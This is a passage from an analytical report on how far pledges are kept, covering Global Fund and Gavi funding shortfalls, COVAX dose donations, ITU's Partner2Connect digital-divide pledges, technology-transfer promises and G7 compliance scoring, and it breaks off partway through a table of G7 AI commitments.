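According to the report, the cuts were due to uncertainty over whether and when donors would pay. Sources told Devex that the main worry was the United States, whose 2026 budget request had no specific line for the Global Fund. More than 100 countries lost money. South Africa's allocation fell by 16%, South Sudan's by 5% and Ghana's by 7%, from $248 million to $229.7 million. Ghana's coordinator said its cuts would fall on monitoring, management, training and travel. Across all countries, budgets for treatment fell by about 5% and those for health systems by about 11%.

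The cut would probably have been deeper without an investment windfall. High interest rates and rising share prices earned the Global Fund $762 million on the cash it was holding, far more than in either of the two previous rounds.

The fund has since added a clause to every letter telling a country its next grant allocation, allowing the fund to take money back. It has also begun to grade pledges by how firm they are. The top grade is for pledges that donors have announced and documented, and the next is for those they have indicated but not made formal. The lowest covers money that nobody has pledged yet, which staff may count if they are 90% confident it will come and expect the donor to announce it within 90 days. Outsiders have to make the same kind of forecast, and the fund's record with it is short but decent. In January 2026 it expected the eighth round to reach $12.89 billion, which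 was about 2% too high.

### Gavi and the Pandemic Fund

Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, asked donors at a summit in June 2025 for $11.9 billion to cover 2026–2030. They pledged a little over $9 billion, about $2.9 billion short by Devex's count. The United States had pledged at least $1.58 billion under President Biden a year earlier, but the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced at the summit that the country would give nothing more. Gavi then cut its five-year budget to about $10 billion.

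As at the Green Climate Fund, the missing American money will not count against Gavi's conversion rate, so anyone judging the reliability of American pledges has to go back to the 2024 announcement. Gavi's round has only just begun, so payments to date would be as poor a guide to its outcome as the 8% is to the Global Fund's.

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, is much smaller and newer. It pays for laboratories, disease surveillance and health workers in poorer countries. Donors put up about $2 billion at the start. The fund asked for another $2 billion in 2024 and raised just under half of that at a pledging event in Rio de Janeiro that October. About two-thirds of the Rio total was an American pledge of up to $667 million, from an administration that left office less than three months later.

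By the end of 2024 the Pandemic Fund had awarded $885 million in grants. Funds of this type normally award only money they already hold, so donors had probably paid in at least that much, or more than 40% of the first $2 billion. This is a respectable start for a new body, but the fund has yet to go through a full cycle, and the Rio pledges depend too heavily on one government to be treated like pledges from the Global Fund's ordinary donors.

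### Vaccine doses for COVAX

In 2021 rich countries pledged vaccine doses as well as money. Gavi, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the vaccine research coalition CEPI had set up COVAX to buy COVID-19 vaccines and share them between rich and poor countries. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. But rich countries had bought most of the early supply for themselves, and in the spring India stopped exporting the vaccines COVAX had relied on, so COVAX came to depend heavily on donated doses.

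In June 2021 the G7 countries promised to share at least 870 million Covid-19 vaccine doses over the following year, aiming to deliver half by December. Other governments also made pledges. In September the head of the WHO complained that rich countries had delivered fewer than 15% of the more than one billion doses they had promised. In October a coalition of campaigners counted 261 million delivered out of 1.8 billion promised, or 14%.

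These low percentages were accurate but easy to misread, because donors had promised many of those doses for 2022. COVAX's own target was 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, and it shipped its billionth, counting both bought and donated vaccine, in mid-January 2022. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, two years after the deadline, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories.

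Individual donors did less well. The United States promised 1.1 billion Covid vaccine doses, through COVAX and directly, and had shipped just under 700 million by 2023, a little over 60%. It gave far more than any other country. Much of its shortfall arose because many countries no longer wanted the vaccine by 2022.

Many of the doses that did arrive were hard to use. In November 2021 COVAX and the African Union's health and vaccine-buying bodies complained jointly that most donations had come at short notice and with little time left before expiry. They asked donors for doses with at least ten weeks of shelf life. A health ministry needs that time to move vaccines to clinics, find staff and syringes, and tell people where to go. UNICEF, which handled the deliveries, said poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses in December alone, mainly because the doses were close to expiry.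 Nigeria destroyed more than a million expired doses that month.

By February 2022 the shortage had become a surplus. COVAX had 436 million doses to hand out, and low-income countries asked for only 100 million. This was partly because of the earlier delays. People who might have queued for a vaccine in mid-2021 had often been infected since, and health workers had gone back to other jobs.

Donors sent doses late because they held on to stock until they were sure they would not need it, so the doses they gave away were often about to expire. They were even slower to share the technology for making vaccines, which would have let poorer countries produce their own.

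### Regular rounds and emergencies

Unlike COVAX, the Global Fund already has a list of grantees, a payment schedule and a history with its donors when they pledge. It also asks for new pledges every three years, when governments that haven't paid have to explain themselves to others that have. This is probably why donors other than the United States pay about nine-tenths of what they announce, and most of the rest is late money or set-asides. But regular rounds did not stop the United States, the largest donor, from falling short. Seven donors provide 82% of the Global Fund's money, so a shortfall from one government can lead to grant cuts.

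Donors do sometimes pay emergency pledges nearly in full. The Global Fund's COVID-19 appeal, which ran alongside its sixth round, raised over $4.2 billion, and donors had paid 98% of it by the end of 2022, a higher share than for any of the fund's regular rounds at the same stage. Donors were frightened, had unusually large budgets and were giving to a fund they knew.

The Global Fund collected its COVID-19 money faster than its regular money, but countries took longer to spend it. By June 2025 they had spent $3.1 billion of the COVID-19 money, or 73%, compared with 91% of what they had budgeted under the regular grants that followed the sixth round. The fund had extended the COVID-19 deadline to the end of that year. Much of the unspent money was for health systems, such as laboratories, which take a long time to build and are also useful in the next epidemic.

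Late payment does relatively little harm to a regular programme. If a donor sends its 2025 instalment in 2026, the Global Fund can usually still buy the same drugs, provided it has not had to cut grants in the meantime. But a vaccine dose meant for a 2021 wave of infections is worth a small fraction as much if it arrives in 2023. COVAX eventually delivered nearly 2 billion doses, close to 100% of the promised quantity, but about 50% had arrived by the deadline, so its final total is a poor base rate for emergency schemes. For an emergency pledge, a forecaster should use the share that arrived by the promised date and then lower it for goods that came too late or too close to expiry to use.

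## What became of promises to close the digital divide?

The Global Fund can track how much of a pledge has arrived because the money goes into its own accounts. For most promises to bring people online, companies, governments and development banks instead spend their own money on their own projects. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, has listed these pledges through Partner2Connect since March 2022. In July 2026, ITU (2026) announced that the list had passed its $100 billion goal almost six months early, with 1,089 pledges worth an estimated $121 billion. ITU's progress data don't cover spending, so they don't show how much of that money has been delivered.

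### What the $121 billion contains

*Partner2Connect. Pledging to drive digital transformation in the hardest-to-connect communities*, ITU's guide for organisations thinking of joining, describes four kinds of pledge. Financial pledges contribute money, programmatic pledges create or expand a programme, policy pledges propose or enact a change in law or regulation, and advocacy pledges promote the aims of Partner2Connect, for example through research or events. Although the headline figure is a sum of money, only 23% of the pledges with a progress report in 2022 were financial, and ITU found roughly the same mix among all pledges.

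The total also includes work that was already under way. ITU's *Over USD 82 billion pledged to Partner2Connect* (2026) explains that the platform accepts existing projects alongside new ones so that organisations can align their current work with its goals and publicise it. In July 2025 Alex Wong, who oversees Partner2Connect at ITU, told a meeting that staff would "chase" anyone who was committed to doing something but had not entered it as a pledge (transcript in Digital Watch's *Partner2Connect High-Level Dialogue*, 2025). This makes sense for a directory of who is doing what, but it means that the total can grow without anyone deciding to do anything new.

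Pledges to Partner2Connect rose by about $39 billion in the four months after early March 2026, from a little over $82 billion. The Asian Development Bank and Microsoft appear to account for some $38 billion of the increase. Without their two pledges, the total would have been about $83 billion, short of the $100 billion goal. Either pledge alone would have brought it just past the goal.

The Asian Development Bank pledged to carry out the Asia-Pacific Digital Highway programme, "aiming to mobilize" $20 billion of public and private investment by 2035. The $20 billion is only a target, and part of it would have to come from investors who have promised nothing. According to ITU's *Flash Edition 13*, the programme is meant to give 200 million people their first reliable broadband and to connect about 300,000 schools. If it works, it will serve Partner2Connect's purpose. But ITU counted the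 money nine years before anyone will be able to say whether the bank reached its target.

Microsoft's pledge is firmer but has much less to do with the digital divide. The company plans to invest about $18 billion in Australia through 2029, mostly in AI and cloud infrastructure, and to teach digital skills to 3 million Australians. ITU set up Partner2Connect with a focus on the hardest-to-connect communities in the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states, though it never limited pledges to them. According to ITU's *Four-year report on the implementation of the strategic plan* (2026), more than 90% of people in high-income countries are online, compared with 23% in low-income ones. In the announcement of its Australian investment, Microsoft also pledged to connect more than 450 community hubs in rural Kenya, which fits Partner2Connect's original focus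 far better, but ITU gave no dollar figure for the Kenyan pledge.

Other large entries are also ordinary commercial investment. Mobily, a Saudi telecoms company, pledged $1.7 billion for data centres, submarine cables and 5G networks, in line with the Saudi government's development plan. Mobily will probably spend the money because it expects to earn it back, and it would very likely have done so without Partner2Connect.

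Even if every pledge were new and fully delivered, the total would cover less than 5% of the $2.6–2.8 trillion that ITU estimates it could cost to give everyone a useful connection by 2030.

### What pledgers have reported

In October 2022 ITU launched an online form for pledgers to report their own progress. By 18 November, according to ITU, 99 of the 263 pledging organisations had used it to report on 202 of the 552 pledges, or 37%. That was a decent response for a form only a month old. International organisations reported on 47% of their pledges, companies on 45% and UN agencies on 38%.

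ITU (2022) announced in December that about 75% of the reported pledges were in progress and on track, and about 10% were complete. The rest were presumably still in planning or had not started.

A year later, pledgers had reported on 280 pledges, almost three-quarters of which were in progress, according to ITU's *New resources targeting tech offer hope for connectivity challenges* (2023). ITU did not give the share that was complete or the total number of pledges, but the total had grown by 55% in a year, which implies roughly 860 to 900. The reporting rate had therefore slipped from 37% to about a third. A news item published at the same time, ITU's *Partner2Connect pledges make gains against the digital divide*, described most of the nearly $37 billion pledged by then as "moving forward as planned". The reports could not support that, because pledgers had confirmed progress on only roughly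 210 pledges, about a quarter of the total.

By March 2026, half of the 492 participating organisations had submitted at least one report. This is better than in 2022, but an organisation that made ten pledges and reported on one counts as having reported. ITU's public dashboard sorts pledges into four stages (not started, planning, in progress and completed) and gives response rates, according to ITU's *How to navigate the #Partner2Connect reports dashboard*. The dashboard has no field for money paid or spent. Its progress figures cover only pledges at least a year old, according to ITU's *Pledge Portal*. That is fair, since a new pledge has nothing to report, but it excludes the pledges that carried the total past $100 billion.

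ITU's announcements of the totals for 2023, 2024 and 2026 included no completion rate, so readers are still most likely to see the 10% rate from 2022.

### How many pledges could be complete?

Ten percent of the 202 reported pledges is about 20. Pledgers had not reported on the other 350. Assuming the reports that did come in were honest, the completion rate for the whole list was between just under 4% (20 out of 552), if none of those 350 was complete, and 67% (370 out of 552), if all of them were.

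If a share *r* of pledges have a report and a share *c* of those are complete, the completion rate for all pledges is between *r* × *c* and *r* × *c* + (1 − *r*). The width of that range is 1 − *r*, the share of pledges with no report, so better information about pledges with reports cannot narrow it.

The same calculation for 2023 uses a rough total of 880, the middle of the implied range. Almost three-quarters of the 280 reported pledges were in progress, so at most about 75 could have been complete. The lowest rate assumes that only the 20 pledges already complete in 2022 were complete in 2023.

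| | November 2022 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges on the list | 552 | About 880 |
| Pledges with a report | 202 (37%) | 280 (about 32%) |
| Reported complete | About 20 | Between 20 and 75 |
| Lowest possible completion rate | 4% | 2% |
| Highest possible completion rate | 67% | 77% |

The range widened after another year of reporting. If the half of organisations that had reported by 2026 made half of the pledges, the range is still at least 50 percentage points wide.

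A forecaster can narrow the range by assuming that pledgers who did not report have done no better than those who did. This is the most natural assumption, because a finished project is easy and pleasant to report, and it puts the 2022 rate between 4% and 10%. It is still a judgment, since some pledgers may not have got round to the form in its first month. But a rate anywhere near 67% would require organisations to have finished hundreds of projects without reporting them.

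A low rate in 2022 was not a sign of failure, because organisations had announced more than 360 of the 552 pledges only that June, at a conference in Kigali, and the platform itself was only eight months old. Building a rural broadband network takes longer than that. The 20 or so completed pledges were probably either small, such as a publication or an event, or nearly finished when they were pledged. A more useful measure would be the completion rate among pledges whose own deadlines have passed. Most of the pledgers who reported in 2022 expected to meet their target dates, but ITU's announcements have not included how many did.

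Counting by value instead of by number gives a firmer limit. The Asian Development Bank and Microsoft pledges make up about 31% of the $121 billion, and neither is due before 2029. Unless one of them is completed early, pledgers can complete at most about 69% of the current total before then.

Partner2Connect publishes figures on the progress of pledges but not on how much of the money has been secured or spent. Data on money would help, and a similar platform already collects them. Generation Equality, a five-year campaign for women's rights convened by UN Women, also relies on pledgers to report on themselves. Halfway through, it had reports on 1,271 commitments (its word for pledges), of which about one in ten was complete and more than nine in ten were on track. Pledgers also reported $47 billion in financial commitments, of which they had secured $20 billion and spent $9.5 billion, or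 20%. Pledges can be on track halfway through a campaign with 20% of the money spent, but a forecaster who saw only the progress figures would be much too confident.

### Three earlier attempts

The G8, a group of large economies that then included Russia, created the Digital Opportunity Task Force at its 2000 summit in Okinawa. Its members, about forty in all, came from governments, companies, charities and international bodies, and some were from developing countries. The task force had no fund and raised no money of its own. Japan had promised $15 billion over five years just before the summit, but that was a national package of aid and other public finance that the task force did not manage.

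The task force wrote an action plan, which the G8 adopted in Genoa in 2001. The task force reported on its members' initiatives at the 2002 summit in Canada and then disbanded. Follow-up passed to the members and to a UN task force on information technology, whose mandate ended in 2005. By the standards of summit bodies, the G8 task force was a success, since it did what the G8 had asked on time. But the G8 had asked for plans and partnerships, and after the task force closed, no one was responsible for checking whether the initiatives survived.

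The Digital Solidarity Fund was meant to fix the lack of money. Senegal's president, Abdoulaye Wade, proposed it during preparations for the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Rich countries preferred existing aid channels, and the Geneva meeting did not agree to create it. Senegal and other supporters, including the cities of Geneva and Lyon, set it up anyway in 2005 as a foundation in Switzerland.

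The fund's main idea was that cities and ministries buying computers or software would require the winning supplier to give it 1% of the contract's value. If enough governments had joined, this would have brought in steady money without fundraising rounds. But the Tunis meeting welcomed the fund only as a voluntary mechanism, and few public buyers adopted the requirement. The richest governments had never wanted the fund, and its founders could not make them contribute. It seems to have raised no more than several million euros, largely in founding contributions from governments and cities, and it closed around 2009.

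Unlike both of these, the World Bank's digital projects had signed loans, budgets and staff to supervise them. The bank's Independent Evaluation Group, which reports to its board rather than its managers, reviewed them in *Capturing Technology for Development* (2011). Between 2003 and 2010 the World Bank Group put $4.2 billion into the information and communications sector. Its support for reforms such as opening telephone markets to competition went fairly well, and countries that received it improved access faster than those that did not. But only about 30% of the projects meant to extend access to poor people or underserved areas achieved that aim.

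The evaluators said this was partly because private mobile phone companies had expanded faster than anyone expected and had overtaken the projects. So a failed project did not always leave people without a phone, since in some places they got one from a company while the public scheme was still getting started.

The 30% success rate is the most useful base rate in this section because it measures whether projects achieved their aim, a stricter test than whether the money was spent, and because it comes from people who were not assessing their own promises. But these projects had already passed the stages at which many pledges fail, so a bare pledge to connect places where companies can't make a profit should probably do worse. Satellite internet may have made such places cheaper to reach since 2011, which is a reason not to go far below 30%. The figure doesn't apply to a pledge like Mobily's,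 since the company is building where it expects customers to pay.

### When the collector is also the reporter

ITU set the $100 billion goal, asked organisations to pledge, announced the totals and publishes the progress data. Supporters that ITU calls champions fund the platform, rather than ITU's regular budget, and they also make pledges themselves. In July 2026 the champions were Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the Chinese equipment maker ZTE, the Emirati telecoms group e& and the Inter-American Development Bank. ITU says that pledgers, not ITU, are responsible for delivering their pledges.

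None of this is evidence that the figures are false, but nobody involved has much reason to look for failures. Removing a dead pledge would lower a total that ITU is trying to raise, and pressing a champion for evidence would mean pressing a funder.

Some pledgers report successes. Microsoft told the platform's December 2025 meeting that its Airband programme had exceeded its connectivity targets in Africa, according to ITU's *Partner2Connect Annual Meeting 15 December 2025* (2025). The Internet Society, a non-profit, reported that it had trained more than the 10,000 people it had promised to train in running internet infrastructure. Cambodia's telecoms ministry reports that an educational broadcasting scheme now serves about 64,000 students. These claims are specific and may well be right. They show that some pledgers deliver, but not how many, because organisations that fall short are unlikely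 to volunteer their results.

ITU has much better information about work done under its own agreements. Its development bureau signed more than 233 partnership agreements worth $60.8 million between January 2023 and August 2025, according to ITU's *Report on the Implementation of the Kigali Action Plan (KAP)* (2025). Over roughly the same period, Partner2Connect pledges grew by about $46 billion, more than 700 times as much. Pledgers spend their money directly, so the two sums were never supposed to match, but the comparison gives a sense of how little of the pledged work ITU can check through its own contracts.

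ITU also estimates internet use without relying on pledgers. By its estimate, the number of people offline fell from 2.7 billion in 2022 to 2.2 billion in 2025. Some of the pledged projects must have helped. But companies were also building networks for their own reasons, as they were in the years that the World Bank's evaluators studied, and many of those networks are now on the Partner2Connect list. We therefore can't separate the effect of the pledges from growth that was coming anyway.

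The record favours Partner2Connect reaching a new total, because ITU decides what counts, accepts existing projects and has just beaten its target. The platform's own progress rates are close to useless for predicting whether a particular pledge will be kept, so forecasters should look for a pledge that an outsider could check.

A few of these pledges are specific enough to check. Claro Ecuador, a mobile operator, pledged $408 million to expand rural coverage and promised to raise its number of 4G sites from 2,842 to 3,202, its radio base stations from 10,406 to 11,576 and the rural parishes it connects from 101 to 121. Anyone who can get the operator's site counts, for instance from the telecoms regulator, will be able to see whether it did. By contrast, the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, pledged to bring organisations together to promote African-language AI, which might be marked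 complete after a single well-attended meeting.

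## Do promises to share technology fare worse than promises of money?

Promises to share technology fare worse than promises of money in the published figures. Donors other than the United States paid nearly everything they pledged to the Green Climate Fund's first two rounds and about nine-tenths of what they pledged to the Global Fund's last completed round. Studies of technology promises mostly find delivery rates between a fifth and two-fifths. Part of the gap arises because researchers usually judge a technology promise by whether anything useful followed, not just whether the money arrived.

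| Promise | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty duty on rich countries to encourage technology transfer to the poorest (1994) | Programmes they reported, 1999–2007 | 22% were technology transfer to the countries concerned |
| Johannesburg partnerships (2002) | Partnerships whose output matched their aims, more than five years on | 36% |
| Climate Technology Centre and Network (2010) | Funds raised in 2020 against plan | About 89% |
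| | Assistance projects completed, 2021–2025 | 147, against a target of about 150 |
| Mission Innovation: double clean energy research spending in five years (2015) | Members' combined spending | Up almost 40% |
| WHO's COVID-19 technology pool (2020) | Leading vaccine makers that joined | None |
| WHO's mRNA vaccine hub (2021) | Licensed vaccines by the start of 2025 | None |

### A treaty duty with no agreed measure

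The promise with the strongest legal force has one of the weakest records. The 1994 TRIPS agreement requires members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to protect patents and other intellectual property. Developing countries regarded technology transfer as part of what they would get in return. Article 66.2 legally binds rich members to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, a UN category that included 50 countries in 2008.

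Governments sent the WTO no reports on TRIPS Article 66.2 until Haiti asked for information in 1998. In *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?*, Moon (2008) reviewed all 56 reports they submitted from 1999 to 2007. Of the 292 programmes in those reports, 90 were aimed at a least developed country in the WTO, and 64 (22%) also transferred technology or skills. Moon defined transfer generously, counting scholarships in technical subjects and support for schools.

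Many of the rest were ordinary aid. Australia listed about $300 million of support for governance without saying which part, if any, involved technology. Ireland reported that it did no technology transfer, but argued that its aid for basic needs helped countries benefit from technology transferred by others.

The 22% measures how much of what governments chose to report was relevant, not how much they delivered. A government that pads its report with unrelated aid lowers the figure without doing any less. In 2007 the United States decided to report only programmes aimed at the least developed countries, which would have raised its share without any change in policy. A more useful measure would be how many of the 64 programmes existed because of the treaty. Moon found only one case, from Sweden, in which a government claimed a direct link.

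Moon (2011) repeated the analysis three years later in *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs* and found little evidence that Article 66.2 of the TRIPS Agreement had led to significant incentives beyond business as usual. In February 2018 the LDC Group (2018), which represents the least developed countries at the WTO, complained that it still could not tell from the reports what the incentives were or whether they resulted in technology transfer.

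The countries that should benefit can do little to enforce the duty. The wording is broad, and JURIST's *Article 66.2 of TRIPS Agreement* (2021) points out that TRIPS treats patents as private rights, so it may be hard to make a government hand over technology it doesn't own. By 2008 no least developed country had brought a case. The treaty does not define technology transfer, and only five of the 22 reporting members (counting the EU as one) offered their own definition. In the 1970s and 1980s, governments tried to settle such matters by negotiating an international code of conduct on technology transfer, but they never finished it.

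### A centre that met its targets

The output of the Climate Technology Centre and Network can be counted. Governments agreed to create it at the UN climate conference in 2010 to help developing countries choose and adopt climate technology. A country submits a request, and the centre pays an expert organisation, usually one from its network, to draft a plan, study a project's feasibility or run a small pilot. The service is free, so the centre depends largely on voluntary contributions from a few governments.

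Outside consultants have reviewed the centre for governments every four or five years. The UN climate convention (UNFCCC) published the review for 2017–2020 as *Report on the second independent review of the effective implementation* (2021). The centre raised about $12.5 million in 2020, against a plan of more than $14 million. Donors missed the $10 million annual target for its core budget in each of the three years to 2020. Donors were only part of the problem, because the centre also spent 25% less than it had budgeted, on average over four years. The reviewers attributed this mainly to weak planning and to partner organisations that had not done work agreed in 2015.

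The centre lowered several of its targets towards what it was already achieving. It had aimed for 20 donors a year, found between five and eight, and lowered the target to 10. It cut its target for donated staff time and services from $2 million a year to between $0.5 million and $1 million, and then met the lower target. It also cut its yearly target for new assistance plans from 50–70 in 2017 to 30–40 in 2019. Lowering a target to match the budget is sensible management, but a forecaster who sees that a body met its target should check whether the target had been lowered.

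Payments to the centre became more erratic after 2020. According to UNFCCC's *Report on the third independent review of the effective implementation* (2026), the centre received $14.2 million in 2022, $4.7 million in 2024 and $9.8 million in 2025. Even so, it had $21.3 million available at the end of 2025, more than two years' income at the recent average, though donors had earmarked about half of that. The reviewers also blamed slow procurement and staff shortages for late projects, and some help arrived after the recipient country no longer needed it.

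The centre did well on outputs. It trained 3,067 people in 2025, twice the upper end of its target, and contributed to 68 policies, plans, laws and similar documents, against a target of 10. Little is known about what countries did with this help. The 2021 reviewers urged the centre to evaluate projects regularly after they ended, and it began to pilot a follow-up form in 2025. Its introductions between technology suppliers and countries often went no further than a first meeting, and few of its projects grew into larger ones with outside finance. There were exceptions, including a programme run with Adaptation Fund money in which 25 pilot projects in 23 countries led to $17 million for expanding the work.

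Even here, people disagreed about what the centre had promised. It mainly supplies advice and know-how, but the 2021 reviewers found that some of those it dealt with had also expected equipment. In its statistics, the centre counts a feasibility study on solar pumps as a completed project, even if the country wanted the pumps themselves.

### Doubling research budgets

The Mission Innovation pledge should have been easier to keep and to check. In 2015 a group of governments promised to double their spending on clean energy research and development within five years. The target was measurable, and the governments controlled the budgets involved.

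Mission Innovation's members fell far short of their pledge to double spending over five years. Climate Policy Lab's *The Important Outcomes of Mission Innovation* puts the rise in combined spending at almost 40%, although that academic research group called the programme a success. Mission Innovation reports that members were spending $5.8 billion a year more by 2020 and had spent an extra $18 billion over the five years. These figures imply that members started from about $15 billion a year. Raising spending in equal steps until it doubled would have added about $45 billion over the period. Members therefore delivered roughly 40% of the promised increase, whether measured by annual spending in 2020 or by the five-year total.

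They fell short partly because they had promised so much. Doubling a budget in five years means raising it by about 15% a year. A 40% rise works out at 7% a year, which is still faster than most public budgets grow. Some of that growth would presumably have happened anyway, so the promise itself added less than 40%.

Sources disagree on which countries kept their promise to double spending on clean energy research. The secretariat names six: Canada, Chile, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Britain. ITIF's *Mission Innovation Phase 2* (2023), from an American think tank that had lobbied for the doubling goal, credits only Britain by the end of 2020, followed by Spain in 2021 and France in 2022. Part of the disagreement may arise because ITIF tracked only some of the members. The rest probably arises because each member defined its own path to the goal, including its baseline and what it counted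 as clean energy research. About a quarter of members kept the promise on time by the secretariat's count.

The wording also gave governments a way out, since they had pledged only to "seek to" double their investment (Mission Innovation, 2021). The pledge also improved the data, because several governments published their energy research spending for the first time. ITIF still thought the figures came too late and were too unreliable, and wanted members to fix them to regain credibility.

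### Vaccine know-how

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the technology that poorer countries most wanted belonged largely to a few companies. In May 2020 the WHO and Costa Rica launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool and invited holders of patents, data and manufacturing know-how to license them through it, so that any qualified manufacturer could use them. About 40 governments eventually backed the pool.

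No leading vaccine maker did so. The United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland, where many of the big vaccine companies have their headquarters, did not sign the founding appeal, and the governments that did sign mostly had no vaccine to share. The first licence, in November 2021, was for an antibody test from Spain's national research council. In May 2022 the US National Institutes of Health licensed 11 of its own technologies, including the stabilised spike protein that several vaccines rely on. Medigen, a small Taiwanese company, offered its vaccine in August 2023, three months after the WHO declared the emergency over. This suggests that public bodies could contribute what they owned, but that governments' support for the pool did little to persuade companies to contribute.

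Companies did share technology outside the pool, on terms they chose. AstraZeneca licensed its vaccine to the Serum Institute of India, which made it in very large quantities. This was the largest transfer of COVID-19 vaccine technology to a developing country, and a count of only the pool's licences would leave it out. It was a commercial contract, with a named manufacturer and a product that buyers had already ordered.

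In June 2021 the WHO announced a second attempt, a hub in South Africa to develop mRNA vaccines and teach other countries to make them. Moderna and BioNTech, Pfizer's partner, declined to help. Moderna had promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but a patent does not explain how to run a factory. Afrigen, the Cape Town company at the centre of the hub, used the published sequence of Moderna's vaccine to make a laboratory version by February 2022, but had to work out much of the production process itself.

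The hub chose 15 partner manufacturers in countries including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Serbia, and began training them. The WHO had expected trials in people to begin in late 2022, but they did not start on time, and by then few countries wanted another COVID-19 vaccine. Afrigen and its partners turned to other diseases, such as tuberculosis. At the start of 2025, none of the partners had a licensed vaccine based on the hub's technology. The hub produced no vaccine for the pandemic, but several countries now have people who know how to make mRNA, which may matter in the next pandemic. Whether the hub failed therefore depends on what the WHO was promising.

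Skills limit technology transfer even when a company is willing to sell. At a panel covered in IP-Watch's *Panel policy answers needed to boost technology transfer to LDCs* (2008), the economist Dominique Foray said that countries able to absorb new technology attract more foreign investment, which makes them better at absorbing it. He warned that the gap between middle-income and low-income countries was growing. Article 66.2 is therefore meant to promote technology transfer to the countries where it is hardest. Countries receiving COVAX's vaccine doses needed clinics and syringes, but a country receiving vaccine technology also needs engineers, clean rooms, a competent drug regulator and buyers for the product.

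### Did the Johannesburg partnerships fail, or fail to report?

The largest sample comes from the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg. Alongside the official agreement, governments, companies, charities and international bodies announced voluntary partnerships, and the UN's register eventually passed 340 entries. Not all of the partnerships were technology projects, but UN guidelines from 2003 said they should result in technology transfer to developing countries and capacity building there. Szulecki, Pattberg and Biermann (2011), in *Explaining Variation in the Effectiveness of Transnational Energy Partnerships*, count 46 that dealt with energy.

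A group of researchers built a database of the partnerships and looked at what they had produced after more than five years. Pattberg and Widerberg (2015), in *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development*, report that about 38% had little or no measurable output, and another 86 were active but on things not directly related to their published aims. They give the sample as 340, but their counts add up only for about 330, the figure in Dodds, in *Partnerships lessons from the first ten years of Type 2 Partnerships*. With a sample of 330, those two groups total 211, which leaves 119 partnerships, or 36%, with output that matched their aims. This is a lenient test, since a partnership could pass it by holding a relevant workshop.

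The 36% delivery rate may be too low, because researchers can count only what partnerships publish. Many had vague goals and no system for monitoring them, and a small partnership might have done useful work without writing it up. Of the roughly 205 partnerships with measurable output, 58% did what they had said they would. The rate for the whole sample would also be 58% if those without measurable output did equally well, and 74% if all of them kept their promises.

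The true figure is probably nearer the bottom of that range. Only about 30% of the partnerships seemed to have any staff, 23% had office space and 15% had a budget plan. These figures also depend on what was disclosed, but organisations with results to show had good reason to report them, as on Partner2Connect. Poor reporting also can't explain the results for the 86 partnerships whose work the researchers could see and compare with their aims.

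Joining the register required little, and some organisations entered work they were already doing. Dodds, who has long followed UN summits, quotes this criticism from a 2003 study. By 2015 only 196 partnerships remained on the register. Dodds's examples of success include the Renewable Energy and Energy Efficiency Partnership, which the British government started in 2002. It had government donors and a governing board, and ran 90 projects in more than 40 countries.

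Better reporting would probably lower the 22%, because governments wrote the reports that Moon studied and had an incentive to make themselves look good. Nobody has looked systematically for long-term effects of the Climate Technology Centre and Network, and these could be larger or smaller than its output figures suggest.

### Comparing promises at the same stage

Much of the difference between money and technology pledges disappears when they are compared at the same stage. The World Bank's loan-funded projects to connect poor or underserved areas succeeded 30% of the time, close to the 36% for the Johannesburg partnerships. At the fundraising stage, the Climate Technology Centre and Network raised 89% of what it had planned for 2020, which would be an ordinary result for a fund.

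The remaining difference is who has to act. A government can deliver promised money on its own. If it promises a vaccine technology that a company owns, the company has to agree, the recipient has to master the process, and someone has to want the product when it is ready. If each of these had, say, an independent 70% chance of happening, all three would happen about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%). The real odds vary from case to case, and the chance that an unwilling company will agree is close to zero. Offers of AI training or computing time don't need another party's agreement when the giver owns what it is offering, but the recipients still need the skills to use it.

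## Why do summit compliance scores look so high?

The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto, reports much higher compliance with promises made at the annual G7 summits than researchers found for promises to share technology. In *G7 AI Governance*, its director, Kirton (2025), puts average compliance at 78% across all subjects and at 92% for AI since 2018. He concludes that governments carry out at home what their leaders promise at summits.

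Both sets of figures can be right, because they measure different things. The group judges whether each government acted in the promised direction, usually within a year. It can rarely judge how much governments delivered, and none of the G7 AI promises it has scored specifies an amount of money, equipment or training.

### How three marks become a percentage

The group gives each of the eight G7 members, including the European Union, one of three marks for each promise it checks: +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. It then averages the marks and converts the result into a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100. These rules come from the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026).

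An average of 0 therefore becomes 50%, so a promise scores 50% even if all eight members start work on it and none finishes. If seven members earn full marks and one gets 0, the average is +0.88 and the score is 94%.

A compliance score of 78% corresponds to an average mark of +0.56, where +1 is full compliance, 0 is partial compliance and −1 is failure. That average means governments got full marks in 56% to 78% of cases. The share is 56% if all the other marks were 0, and 78% if they were all −1. The score therefore equals the share of promises fully kept only if no government got partial marks.

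Outright failure on digital promises is so rare that converting the scores to percentages always raises the figure. The group checked six digital promises from the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, which makes 48 marks. In the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), 39 marks were +1, nine were 0 and none was −1. Members earned full marks 81% of the time, but the average score after conversion was 91%.

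### What the 92% covers

G7 leaders made 127 summit promises on AI and quantum technology between 2018 and 2025, about 105 of them on AI. The 92% average covers four of these promises, made between 2018 and 2023. The table also includes three that the group has scored since.

| Summit | What the leaders promised | Deadline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | To promote retraining programmes for people at risk of being left out | None | 75% |
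| 2019 | To keep exploring ways to share AI research and best practice | None | 100% |
| 2021 | To aim to rally partners around a human-centred approach to AI | None | 94% |
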